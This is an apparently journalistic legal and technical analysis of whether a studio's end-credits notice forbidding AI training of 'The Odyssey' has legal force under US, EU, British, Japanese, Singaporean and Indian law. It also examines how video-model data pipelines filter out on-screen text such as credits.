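Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, also restricts the removal of "copyright management information" that accompanies a copyrighted work. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 17* includes "Terms and conditions for use of the work". Universal's statement that nobody may use the film to train AI fits that description fairly well.

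But the list also includes the film's title, the name of the copyright owner, and the writers, performers and director named in the credits. A developer that cut the credits off *The Odyssey* would remove all of these along with the notice. The studio could therefore bring much the same claim even if the credits did not mention AI.

The plaintiff must prove that the developer removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". The section separately covers distributing works from which someone has removed the information. The distributor must know about the removal, and the same requirement about infringement applies.

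Statutory damages are between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. If a court counted one violation per film, damages for a catalogue of 150 films would be between $375,000 and $3.75 million. Most courts do not require copyright registration for this kind of claim, which makes it attractive to owners who never registered their works.

The law also allows "any person injured" by a violation to sue, not just the copyright owner. A director might therefore have a claim against a developer that deliberately removed the director's name from a film, but would have to show that the removal caused a real injury. Nobody appears to have tried this against an AI company over a film.

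A studio that sues over the removal of a notice may have to show that the removal injured it. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI for removing copyright information from their articles, and Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024. She wrote that the sites were really objecting to OpenAI's use of their articles "to develop ChatGPT without compensation", according to Nieman Lab. A studio could face the same response if its real complaint was about training.

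Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed in a similar case brought by The Intercept, another news site. In his view, removing the information interfered with the owner's property in a way that copyright law has long recognised as harmful, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). He let The Intercept pursue OpenAI for the removal. eWeek's *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Lawsuit* reported that he dismissed its claim over distribution and its claims against Microsoft.

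A claim that a notice was removed can fail if the copy never contained it. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding tools Copilot and Codex had reproduced their work without attribution. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury but rejected their claim because the tools had created new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

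If a video generator produces a shipwreck like the one in *The Odyssey*, the studio cannot win under section 1202 just by showing that the new clip lacks its notice. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that similarity may still be evidence that someone removed copyright management information from a copy, even though the trade association had supported the defendants. The programmers in that case also had an argument about the copies used for training, but the court refused to consider it because they had forfeited it. The version of the claim most relevant to Universal therefore remains open.

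Anthropic cited the decision a day later in its dispute with music publishers, who accuse it of violating the same section. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reported that the court was due to hear both sides' motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on 21 October.

Some scholars read the law more broadly. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes it as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its licence or terms of use with it. On that reading, a developer could break the law just by copying *The Odyssey* without the credits. The wording of the section weighs against this reading, since it refers to removing or altering information. In practice the difference may be small for films, because a developer that starts with a complete file and keeps everything except the credits has removed them on either reading.

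A court that finds AI training to be fair use may also reject a claim over the removal of copyright information. In *Kadrey*, the authors alleged that Meta had stripped this information from their books so that Llama would be less likely to reproduce it and reveal what was in its training data. Judge Chhabria let the claim proceed in March 2025 but rejected it that June, two days after ruling that the training was fair use. He reasoned that fair use is not infringement, so removing the information could not have helped Meta commit or conceal infringement. He also thought it made no sense for Congress to exempt fair users from liability for infringement but hold them liable because they "removed some boilerplate".

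A federal court in New Jersey took the opposite view in 2015, but Chhabria considered and rejected its reasoning. If other judges follow him, a studio will be able to use section 1202 only where the training itself is unlawful. In those cases the studio can already recover up to $150,000 for each registered film, so a further $25,000 would rarely change its decision on whether to sue.

**Whether the developer meant to remove the notice.** The most relevant case for Universal's notice concerns digital 3D models. In February 2023, the website Sketchfab introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists can add to the pages where they publish their models. The tag signals to automated software that the work may not be used for generative AI. *Class Action Complaint* (Beaulier, 2026) alleges that Meta ignored or removed such tags when it trained SAM 3D, a system that makes 3D objects from flat pictures. Meta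 allegedly found the models through Objaverse-XL, a dataset of more than ten million 3D objects.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in August 2026. He accepted that the tag was copyright management information, that Meta had removed it and that Meta had grounds to know this, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). But Austin Beaulier, the artist who sued, had not plausibly alleged that the removal was intentional. Meta had converted every file into a format it could use for training, which removed the tags as a side effect. Breyer compared this to cropping photographs into thumbnails. He also held that using the models inside the company did not count as distributing them.

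The ruling helps Universal by treating a refusal of AI training as information that section 1202 protects, but it does not help Universal prove intent. A developer that drops the credits because scrolling names are poor training material could say that losing the notice was a side effect too. Universal would need something like an internal message showing that staff wanted to hide where the film came from. An automatic filter designed to find and delete copyright notices might also be enough, since the developer would find it hard to explain as a change of format.

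Breyer left room for such evidence by giving Beaulier 21 days to amend the claims, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). Beaulier had also filed similar cases against Nvidia, Microsoft and Roblox, according to AI Law Wiki's *Beaulier v NVIDIA et al*. The publishers led by Elsevier allege more directly that Meta removed copyright information to conceal the origins of their works, and they will need to prove it.

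Ziff Davis has got further with its claim in New York. It alleged that OpenAI's copies of its articles lacked copyright information, according to the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025). Judge Stein let the claim of intentional removal go ahead, as Sookman (2025) explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. He ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient, not on whether they were true. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for summary judgment in a group of cases that includes this one (*Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026).

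### Breaking copy protection

Section 1201 covers a different act, which is breaking the technology that controls access to a work, for example by decrypting a protected film disc. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 17, Chapter 12*, a measure controls access if people ordinarily need some information, process or treatment authorised by the owner to get to the work. The notice in *The Odyssey* does not do this, since anyone who can read it already has access to the film.

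Ziff Davis tried to apply this section to its robots.txt files, which list what web crawlers should leave alone, alleging that OpenAI's crawler had ignored them. Stein dismissed the claim, writing that such a file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, Courthouse News reported. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) then refused to let Ziff Davis add new allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of the files.

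In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Goldman wrote that if he were a scraper, he would cite the decision to argue that robots.txt instructions are legally irrelevant. A section 1201 claim based on Universal's notice has even less chance of succeeding, because a robots.txt file is at least written for the software that collects the data.

If a developer decrypted a disc of *The Odyssey*, Universal could sue over the decryption with or without the notice. Statutory damages are only $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or $30,000 to $375,000 for 150 discs if the court counted one act per disc. The claim's main advantage is that fair use may not excuse the decryption. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York upheld an order against a website that had published a program for decrypting DVDs. The court rejected the argument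 that fair use guarantees access to a film in the format most convenient to copy.

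## Whether a line in the credits is a valid opt-out in Europe and elsewhere

The notice in *The Odyssey* is more likely to have legal effect in the European Union than in the United States. American fair use does not depend on the owner's agreement, but the EU's general exception for data mining stops applying once an owner has validly opted out. A line in the credits is probably a valid opt-out for offline copies. It is more doubtful for copies offered online, where the opt-out should be machine-readable, and courts have not settled what that means.

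### Who may mine a film

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes Directive 2019/790, which defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and correlations. Training a video model fits that definition fairly well, although the EU adopted the directive in 2019, before generative AI was in wide use.

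Article 3 of the directive covers scientific research by universities and other research organisations that are non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It also covers libraries, museums and archives, including film archives. All of these institutions need lawful access to a work to copy it for mining, but the owner can't opt out, as Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright calls for overhaul* explains. Article 7 makes contract terms that conflict with this exception unenforceable.

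The limits of Article 3 are not entirely clear. EU legislation contains little formal definition of scientific research, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more*, and the directive's preamble allows research organisations to work with private companies. Such a partnership would not by itself give a developer a way around the notice. Article 3 permits copying, not publication, so a university could not simply hand its film files to the developer. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons asks for a right to share research datasets with the public.

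Article 4, the general exception that commercial developers can use, has three conditions:

- The developer must have lawful access to the film.
- It may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires, a limit that Euroconsumers (2026) also noted in its response to a Commission review of copyright law. A permanent library of films, like the library of books that Anthropic built, would be hard to justify on this basis.
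- The owner must not have reserved the right to mine the film.

Universal's notice matters only to the last of these. A developer that takes *The Odyssey* from a pirate site falls outside the exception and needs a licence even if the studio never objected. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, takes the same view of pirated copies.

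### How the rule applies to *The Odyssey*

Under Article 4(3), the owner must reserve rights expressly and in an appropriate manner. If *The Odyssey* carries the same text as *The Bad Guys 2*, the notice is certainly express, since it names data mining, AI training and the article itself. It is less clear whether the end of a film is an appropriate place for it.

Recital 18 gives the most detailed guidance. A recital is part of a directive's preamble, which helps courts interpret the rules but is not itself a rule. For content "made publicly available online", the recital treats only machine-readable reservations as appropriate, such as those in metadata or the terms and conditions of a website or service. In other cases, an owner may use other means, such as "a unilateral declaration". A statement in the credits qualifies because Universal makes it without anyone's agreement.

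The notice should therefore be valid while a film is showing only in cinemas, but it is nearly useless then. A ticket does not provide a copy to analyse, and studios send cinemas encrypted files under contract. A developer that filmed the screen or took a cinema's file would lack lawful access, so it could not rely on Article 4 even without the notice.

A film on Blu-ray is not online, so a printed refusal could again be enough. A developer that buys the disc has lawful access at least to watch it, but most film discs are encrypted. According to *EuGH-Gutachten*, Cornelißen's (2026) German summary of Szpunar's opinion, Szpunar thinks the condition of lawful access rules out breaking technical protection. If the Court of Justice agrees, a developer that decrypted the disc would lose the exception whether or not the credits were a valid opt-out.

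The notice could be more useful once *The Odyssey* reaches free television. Some European channels broadcast without encryption, and a company that records one of them has an argument that it accessed the film lawfully. Unless the channel also streams the film, nobody has put it online, so Universal could rely on a unilateral declaration such as the notice. The company could then need a licence to mine the film that it would not have needed otherwise. However, broadcasters often shorten the credits or shrink them to make room for a trailer, which could cut the notice or make it unreadable.

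If a copy of *The Odyssey* has lost the notice, Universal can still argue that it reserved its rights in the film as a whole, because Article 4(3) refers to the use of "works", not of particular copies. A developer would reply that a reservation it had no means of finding was not made in an appropriate manner. Universal's argument is closer to the wording, but the developer's has some force, because the requirement would mean little if an owner could satisfy it by putting a notice anywhere.

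### Whether words in the picture are machine-readable

The notice is a weaker opt-out once the studio sells or rents the film online. Universal could still argue that a film behind a paywall is not "publicly" available and so does not need a machine-readable reservation. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* supports a similar rule, with machine-readable reservations for the open web and human-readable statements for material behind access controls.

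That would be a sensible compromise, but the law may not permit it. EU copyright law already uses the phrase "making available to the public" for services that let people choose when and where to see a work, such as paid streaming. If "publicly available online" has a similar meaning, a film on a rental service is publicly available even though each customer pays.

Universal could also rely on the wording of Article 4(3), which mentions machine-readable means only as an example. The recital makes them a requirement, but the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override the article it introduces. This argument would be harder to make in Germany, because each member state puts the directive into its own law, and section 44b of the German copyright act states that a reservation for works available online is effective only if it is machine-readable.

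The studio would then have to show that on-screen text in a film meets that standard. Software can recognise text in video, and a capable AI model can understand a sentence forbidding AI training. The recital's example of website terms also helps the studio, since those terms are usually ordinary prose written for people.

Software that collects web pages can find a site's terms without downloading the whole site. To find Universal's notice, however, a developer has to obtain the film, decode it and search the final minutes for one sentence among thousands of names. By then, the developer has made the copy that the notice was supposed to prevent. The developer could still delete the film before training, so the notice could have some effect, but this procedure is a poor fit for a rule meant to let software sort millions of works automatically. A court could accept the notice on the ground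 that current technology can read it. Universal would have a much safer argument if it also put the refusal in the file's metadata and on the pages where people obtain the film.

### What national courts have decided

In the leading case on the form of an opt-out, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit organisation, for copying one of his photographs. He had supplied it to a stock agency whose website terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content. In 2021 LAION downloaded the agency's preview image while building LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures with their descriptions. LAION's software checked whether each picture matched its description, and the lawsuit concerned the copy made for this check.

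LAION argued that the agency's terms were not machine-readable, according to SAA, which represents European collecting societies for screenwriters and directors. The regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. The court considered companies' commercial use of the dataset irrelevant because LAION itself had published it free of charge for research.

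The judges did not need to decide whether the opt-out was valid, but they discussed it. They leaned towards accepting ordinary language as machine-readable if current software could understand it. They pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to detect reservations. On this reasoning, it would be odd for companies whose models understand language to claim that their software cannot understand a refusal. Todisco says in *AI Training and Copyright* that the court recognised such an opt-out as valid, which overstates a remark that did not decide the case.

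Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The higher regional court in Hamburg held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the one for research. It judged the opt-out by the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy, and was not persuaded that software could then reliably interpret the agency's terms and act on them. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

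The appeal ruling is less damaging to Universal than it was to Kneschke. Software reads text far better in 2026 than it did in 2021, and anyone who copied *The Odyssey* did so in 2026 at the earliest. But the ruling puts the burden of proof on the owner, so Universal would need evidence that software that collects films could have found the sentence and acted on it. Showing that a chatbot understands the sentence when somebody pastes it in would not be enough.

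LAION's success under Article 3 is harder to apply to films. LAION published links rather than pictures, so anyone who used the dataset had to download the pictures from their original locations. A list of links to feature films would be of little use to a developer unless the films were openly available on the web, and most of those copies would be pirated.

A Dutch case shows that an opt-out can be invalid even when it is addressed to software. DPG Media and other news publishers sued HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company that collected their online articles. The publishers had used robots.txt to exclude certain AI companies' crawlers by name. In October 2024 the district court in Amsterdam held that this was not a valid reservation against HowardsHome, whose crawler the publishers had not excluded. Universal's wording avoids that mistake because it applies to everybody, but it lacks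 an advantage of the publishers' files, which software could read.

GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, won a case against OpenAI in Munich without needing an opt-out. It had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, much of which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the regional court held that the model itself contained the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The mining exception did not apply because it covers copies made to analyse works, and the court did not regard storing a work in a finished model as part of any analysis. The decision was open to appeal.

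If other courts follow Munich, Universal could win against the developer of a model that reproduces scenes from *The Odyssey* almost exactly, even if the studio's notice were invalid. The notice would matter more if the model had been trained on the film without memorising it, because Universal's complaint would then be about the copies used for training, which the exception can cover.

### The first AI case at the EU Court of Justice

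None of those rulings binds courts in other member states. The Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Article 4 for the whole EU, and it now has its first case about generative AI. A Hungarian operator of news websites, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 April 2025, a court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice for guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller, reported that the Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026.

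Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges on how to decide, delivered his opinion on 3 November and recommended that they not answer the Hungarian court's two questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives his reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" that press publishers' special right covers.

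He nevertheless took the view that the mining exception generally permits training, which supports the developers. Some critics argue that the EU wrote the exception for analysing works, not for building systems that compete with them. If they were right, Article 4 would not cover AI training, developers would need permission from every owner, and Universal could win without an opt-out. On Szpunar's view, the owner of a lawfully accessible film has to opt out to prevent commercial training.

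Szpunar also considered the three-step test, an international rule that copyright exceptions must apply only to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. He concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading of the mining exception. But he was considering language models, and a studio could argue that a video generator trained on feature films competes more directly with those films, much as American copyright owners argue under the fourth factor of fair use.

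His comments on opt-outs are more encouraging for owners. Cornelißen reports that he accepts robots.txt and Google's own control, Google-Extended, as valid opt-outs for online content. Even a reservation in a website's terms may be enough if today's crawlers can interpret it reliably. That is close to the view of the Hamburg trial judges, and it makes the main question how reliable the software is. By that standard, a sentence in a film's credits is harder to defend as an opt-out than one in a website's terms, because a crawler designed to read web pages doesn't need to process video.

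The opinion does not bind the court, though the judges often follow such advice. Szpunar warned that on hypothetical matters "I will sometimes express a provisional view only". The judges have begun their deliberations and may follow his recommendation to leave the questions about training unanswered. Universal would then have no ruling on those questions, only an influential opinion to argue about.

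### What the AI Act requires of developers

Copyright law mostly leaves Universal to find an infringement and sue. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a public authority enforces. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technology. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

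The Act can apply to video generators. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that turns text into video may count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations. Developers of the large generators that worry film-makers would have difficulty avoiding the duty, though a small model for one narrow task would probably fall outside it.

The duty covers only reservations that satisfy Article 4(3), so a developer's policy can ignore Universal's notice if it does not. But the reference to state-of-the-art technology makes it harder for a developer to use primitive software as an excuse for missing a notice. A company that uses AI to label every shot in its training videos could hardly claim that it cannot read the words in them.

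The code of practice for general-purpose models, which several large developers have signed, turns the duty into more specific promises. Slides from a meeting of the web standards body (W3C, 2025) quote two of them. Signatories must use crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt and must comply with "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". A sentence in a film is not a protocol in any ordinary sense, so a developer could follow the code without ever looking at the credits. Both promises also concern web crawling, so they don't cover films that a company records from television or buys on disc.

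The code preserves owners' right to opt out by other appropriate means, so a developer's compliance with it does not prove that no valid opt-out exists. The European Parliament welcomed the code's general direction but noted "remaining shortcomings" and urged the Commission's AI Office to enforce it robustly.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and order them to take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $150,000 in American statutory damages for one film.

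That comparison makes the notice look stronger than it is, however. The fine would punish a failure to have or follow a proper policy, and none of the money would go to Universal. According to the Act's preamble, the AI Office should check whether a provider has met its obligations, but not assess the training data work by work. Universal could complain about a developer that ignores every reservation in films, but it should not expect the office to investigate the use of *The Odyssey* in particular.

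**Training outside Europe.** Copyright is territorial, so American law normally applies when a developer copies *The Odyssey* in California. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act says that every company offering a general-purpose model in the EU should respect opt-outs made under EU law, wherever it trained the model. The aim is to stop developers from training in a country with looser rules and then selling the result in Europe.

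This makes Universal's citation of European law somewhat relevant to American developers, but through enforcement by the Commission rather than a European copyright lawsuit. The binding text requires only a policy to comply with EU law, and it is unclear how far the preamble can extend that duty. The European Parliament wants territoriality interpreted so that EU copyright law applies to any model on the European market, and wants Europe to bar models that do not comply. Its request suggests that the law does not already clearly provide for this.

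### The search for an agreed opt-out

With a European standard for opt-outs, Universal would know how to opt out and developers would know what to look for. On 1 December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which machine-readable protocols it should recognise, intending to publish a list of those that were generally agreed on. Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, told the Commission on 19 October 2026 that there was still "no agreed standard". It also complained that existing tools such as robots.txt were not respected, and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs.

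The technology industry also wants a standard. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published by a project of the trade association CCIA, warns that mandating ineffective mechanisms could make AI development harder and more expensive, and prefers international standardisation. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta helped fund, defends the European opt-out as a balanced approach but argues that it needs clear criteria and standardised, machine-readable reservations. Under either proposal, a sentence in the credits would be of little use for films online. Their preference suits developers, but they have a point about scale, because nobody can check millions of videos if each owner puts the refusal in a different place.

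The European Parliament is more critical of the present system, calling the available opt-outs "often impractical" and lacking in transparency. It asked the Commission to assess a small number of standard formats, with the EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) keeping the list of exclusions. It insisted that a new mechanism should not cancel refusals owners had already expressed.

A register would solve the problem of copies that lack the credits. Universal could enter *The Odyssey* once, and the refusal would apply to the film on television, on disc or in a clip on somebody else's website. Developers would still need a way to recognise the film in each form. New films would largely no longer need the notice, though it might still be useful as evidence of an earlier refusal. But the resolution is only a request to the Commission and has no legal force, so Universal can't rely on a register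 yet.

### Britain, Japan, Singapore and India

Universal's notice refers to the laws of "all jurisdictions", but the EU is unusual in letting owners opt out. Elsewhere the notice mostly has no effect, either because training already requires the studio's permission or because the law does not let the studio refuse.

| Place | Training on a lawfully obtained copy | What the notice changes |
|---|---|---|
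| EU, film available only offline | Lawful unless the owner has opted out | Probably makes a licence necessary |
| EU, film available online | Lawful unless the owner has opted out | Disputed, because the notice may not be machine-readable |
| EU, scientific research under Article 3 | Lawful | Nothing |
| Britain | A commercial developer generally needs a licence | Nothing |
| Japan | Generally lawful | Nothing by itself |
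| Singapore | Lawful if the developer meets the conditions | Nothing |
| India | Unsettled | Nothing under the proposed compulsory licence |

**Britain** allows unlicensed copying for computational analysis only for non-commercial research. A company that copies *The Odyssey* there to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence, even without a notice in the credits. The notice would have been important under the broader exception that ministers dropped, because that exception included an opt-out.

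A developer can avoid this rule by training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of its image generator, but dropped that part of the case because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an "infringing copy", because the model did not store Getty's photographs. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling a week later, although the laws and evidence differed. In December the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal its rejection of the "infringing copy" argument.

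Japan has one of the most permissive rules. Article 30-4 of its copyright act allows people to use a work for data analysis, and more generally for purposes other than enjoying what it expresses. The reasoning is that using software to extract patterns from *The Odyssey* is different from watching it as a film. The act has no opt-out, and 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs indicates that an owner's objection alone does not remove a work from the exception.

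Japan's exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. It may also not apply if a developer trains a model on a particular film so that the model reproduces the film's creative expression, since people would then enjoy that expression through the model. Under the agency's guidance, technical barriers carry more weight than statements. A developer could cause unreasonable prejudice by evading a block on a collection of works that the owner sells, or plans to sell, for data analysis. In Japan, Universal would therefore be better off offering its films as a paid dataset and protecting the files than printing a refusal in the credits.

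**Singapore** goes further in protecting developers. Its Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for computational data analysis, including commercial analysis, and expressly defines this to include using works as examples to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access to the film, may not use the copy for anything else, and may share it only to verify the results or for joint research.

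Section 187 of the act makes contract terms void to the extent that they exclude or restrict this exception. Even if a developer signed an agreement with Universal not to analyse *The Odyssey*, that promise could be unenforceable in Singapore, and a notice that nobody has agreed to is unlikely to have more force. The studio could still charge for access or encrypt its files, because a developer that gets around a paywall does not have lawful access.

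**India** might entitle studios to payment for AI training on their films but give them no right to refuse it. Its current law allows fair dealing with works for limited purposes, including private research, but it is unclear whether these cover commercial AI training. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, partly to settle that question.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would pay royalties once they earned money from their models. A central body would collect the royalties and distribute them to copyright owners, who could not opt out. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade association, dissented, preferring a text and data mining exception that let owners opt out.

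Under the committee's proposal, Universal would be paid for the use of *The Odyssey* but could not refuse the use or negotiate the price. A studio that mainly wanted income would be better off than under the Japanese rule, but the proposal would not help it keep the film out of training. The European Parliament has rejected a related idea, a global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment, because it wants owners to remain free to decide whether to license their works and at what price.

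## Whether the notice reaches those who collect training data

Technical reports on video models suggest that few developers will see Universal's notice. Developers use automatic filters to remove clips full of text, so end credits are likely to be among the first parts of a film removed, and the remaining clips don't carry the notice. Universal could also use machine-readable opt-outs, but most of these apply to a web address rather than a film, and crawlers don't always obey them.

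### How a film becomes training data

The best-known companies disclose the least about how they process training data. *VidaForge* (2026), a paper on open-source software for preparing video data, compares the technical reports of leading models and finds that many include little or nothing on the subject. Most of the detailed accounts come from Chinese companies and open-source projects, so the makers of closed models may work differently.

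To train on a film, a developer first needs a copy of it. *SkyReels-V2* (2025) reports that Skywork AI, which wanted a model that could produce film-like video, gathered more than 280,000 films and 800,000 television episodes, totalling over 6.2 million hours. It describes the collection only as "self-collected". *CineOrchestra* (2026) instead used one-minute pieces of licensed films and programmes. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) states that ByteDance prioritises legally sourced material and screens sources for compliance before processing them. That screening would be a sensible point to check for an owner's refusal, but ByteDance's description does not mention opt-outs.

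Software then cuts each video into shots wherever the picture changes abruptly between neighbouring frames. ByteDance keeps clips to 12 seconds or less. Tencent uses clips of 2 to 10 seconds, according to its *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). A three-hour film would become 1,080 ten-second clips, and the notice would be in one or two of them.

Next, filters remove clips that are blurred, static, unattractive or nearly identical to others. Tencent started with more than 10 million hours of video and kept about 800 million clips, which even at the full ten seconds each would total only 2.2 million hours. *LynnReal-Omni* (2026) was far more selective. Its final dataset took up about 0.6% of the original storage space and usually included only one clip from each source video.

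An AI model writes a caption for each surviving clip. Tencent's captions describe the action and details such as the type of shot, the lighting and the atmosphere. A caption for a scene from *The Odyssey* might describe a wooden ship in a storm at dusk. It would not need to include Universal's name or the terms on which the studio released the film.

Finally, the developer trains the model on the clips and captions. Skywork AI uses a method called flow matching. The software converts a clip into a compressed set of numbers, x₁, and mixes it with random noise, x₀, in a proportion t:

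xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

If t is 0.3, the mixture is 30% clip and 70% noise. The model receives the mixture and the caption and predicts x₁ − x₀, the clip minus the noise. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its error. After many repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and produce a video that fits a caption.

If a shot of Universal's notice reached this stage, the model would learn something about how lines of small lettering look on a screen. The procedure doesn't train the model to follow instructions that appear in a clip.

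### What the filters do to end credits

Developers have a practical reason to remove clips that contain a lot of text. *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023) reports that early versions of the model tended to fill videos with unwanted writing. The researchers therefore ran a text detector on the first, middle and last frames of each clip, and dropped the clip if text covered more than 7% of the frame.

Several later developers set stricter limits. *Goku* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discarded a clip if its largest block of text covered more than 2% of the frame, or 1% for higher-resolution training. *Sekai2* (2026) also uses a 2% limit. On a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 2% is about 41,500 pixels, roughly the area of a line of text 1,000 pixels wide and 41 pixels high. A paragraph of legal wording would easily exceed that if the software measured it as one block.

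Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024) and *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) also describe removing text-heavy video, but neither gives an exact limit. In October 2026, *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* described a dataset of 20 million scenes that excluded text-heavy ones.

Some credits would get through the text filters. Because Ge and colleagues measure only the largest block of text, small and widely spaced names might pass their looser limit. One filter in *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) looks for text that stays in the same place, such as a channel logo, so scrolling credits might escape it. *Open-Sora Plan* (2024) crops out text near the edges of the frame but leaves text in the middle. Credits on a plain background could still fail a later test for black screens or visual appeal.

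Alibaba also collects some text deliberately so that its model can write words in Chinese and English. According to *Wan* (2025), it excludes videos with too much text from the main dataset, but separately gathers images that contain text and uses recognition software to read the words in images and videos. A language model then works those words into the captions. A frame from the credits of *The Odyssey* could in principle enter the dataset this way, as a sample of lettering with "This work may not be used to train AI" in its caption.

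*VidaForge* gives developers some reason to filter less. It trained small models either once on about 580,000 varied clips or twice on about 290,000 clips that had passed its filters, one of which measured visible text. The broader set scored slightly higher on a standard test of video generation, 60.6 against 59.7. The experiment covered only early training and tested the filters together, so it does not show that credits are useful. If developers did relax their filters, more credits would end up in training data, but the models still wouldn't follow instructions in them.

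A developer that wanted to respect the notice could do so with existing tools. *Automatic Detection of Intro and Credits in Video* (2025) describes a system that labels each second of a video as main content or as part of the opening or closing credits. The developer could then use text recognition to search the credits for a refusal. The software in *VidaForge* records which source video each clip came from, so a developer with similar records that found the notice in one clip could remove every clip taken from that film.

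The *LynnReal-Omni* pipeline already reads the text in sampled frames to find advertisements, watermarks and subtitles. Its developers, Alibaba and ByteDance all list their filters in detail, but none of them lists a search for notices refusing AI training. The omission looks more like indifference than an attempt to hide anything, which matters because American liability for removing terms of use depends on intent.

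### Trailers, clips and the copy posted on X

Trailers usually lack the notice, as the sceptical lawyers pointed out, and so do most scenes that fans post. Developers also download public datasets of short videos. *Open-Sora Plan* used about 21 million videos from one of these, Panda-70M, and about 3 million from another that draws on YouTube Shorts. A thirty-second scene from *The Odyssey* could reach a developer this way without the notice, even if Universal had put it in every cinema print, disc and download.

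Somebody also posted a complete copy of *The Odyssey* on X in late July 2026, soon after the film opened. Variety confirmed that the copy was genuine and high-quality, according to TechSpot (2026). It drew over 2.1 million views in roughly two and a half hours before X replaced it with a takedown notice. A second, lower-quality copy drew almost 50,000 views before it was removed. Cremona (2026), in *Universal responds after The Odyssey leaks online*, quotes the studio's statement that it "immediately initiated takedown protocols".

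No evidence has emerged that anyone used either copy to train AI. TechSpot reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, said his Grok Imagine tool will make its own "historically accurate" version of the story, but that does not show that anyone trained the tool on Nolan's film. The view count is not evidence either, since most viewers presumably watched some of the post without saving the file.

The leak shows how a developer could obtain the film without receiving a usable refusal. Suppose a company that collects video had saved the first copy before X removed it. If the uploader had included the credits, the file would have contained the notice. But social networks normally compress uploaded videos again, which often removes any metadata attached to the original. Universal also had no control over the instructions that X's website gives to crawlers, which X sets, or over the post's privacy settings,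 which the uploader controlled.

The company's software would then have cut the film into shots, probably discarded the credits, and written captions for the rest. Universal's takedown request would have removed the post but not the company's copy. A person at the company might well have recognised the film and known, even without the notice, that a new Hollywood release on X was pirated. But an automatic system that processes millions of files might not have had a person look at this one.

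### Refusals that software can read

The European rules favour machine-readable opt-outs for works online, and several formats are available or in development. The formats differ in what they attach to, which determines whether an opt-out stays with a film when someone copies it.

The oldest way to give crawlers instructions is robots.txt, a file that websites have used since the 1990s. It covers only the site it is on, so Universal could not use it to protect a trailer that someone else had posted on another site.

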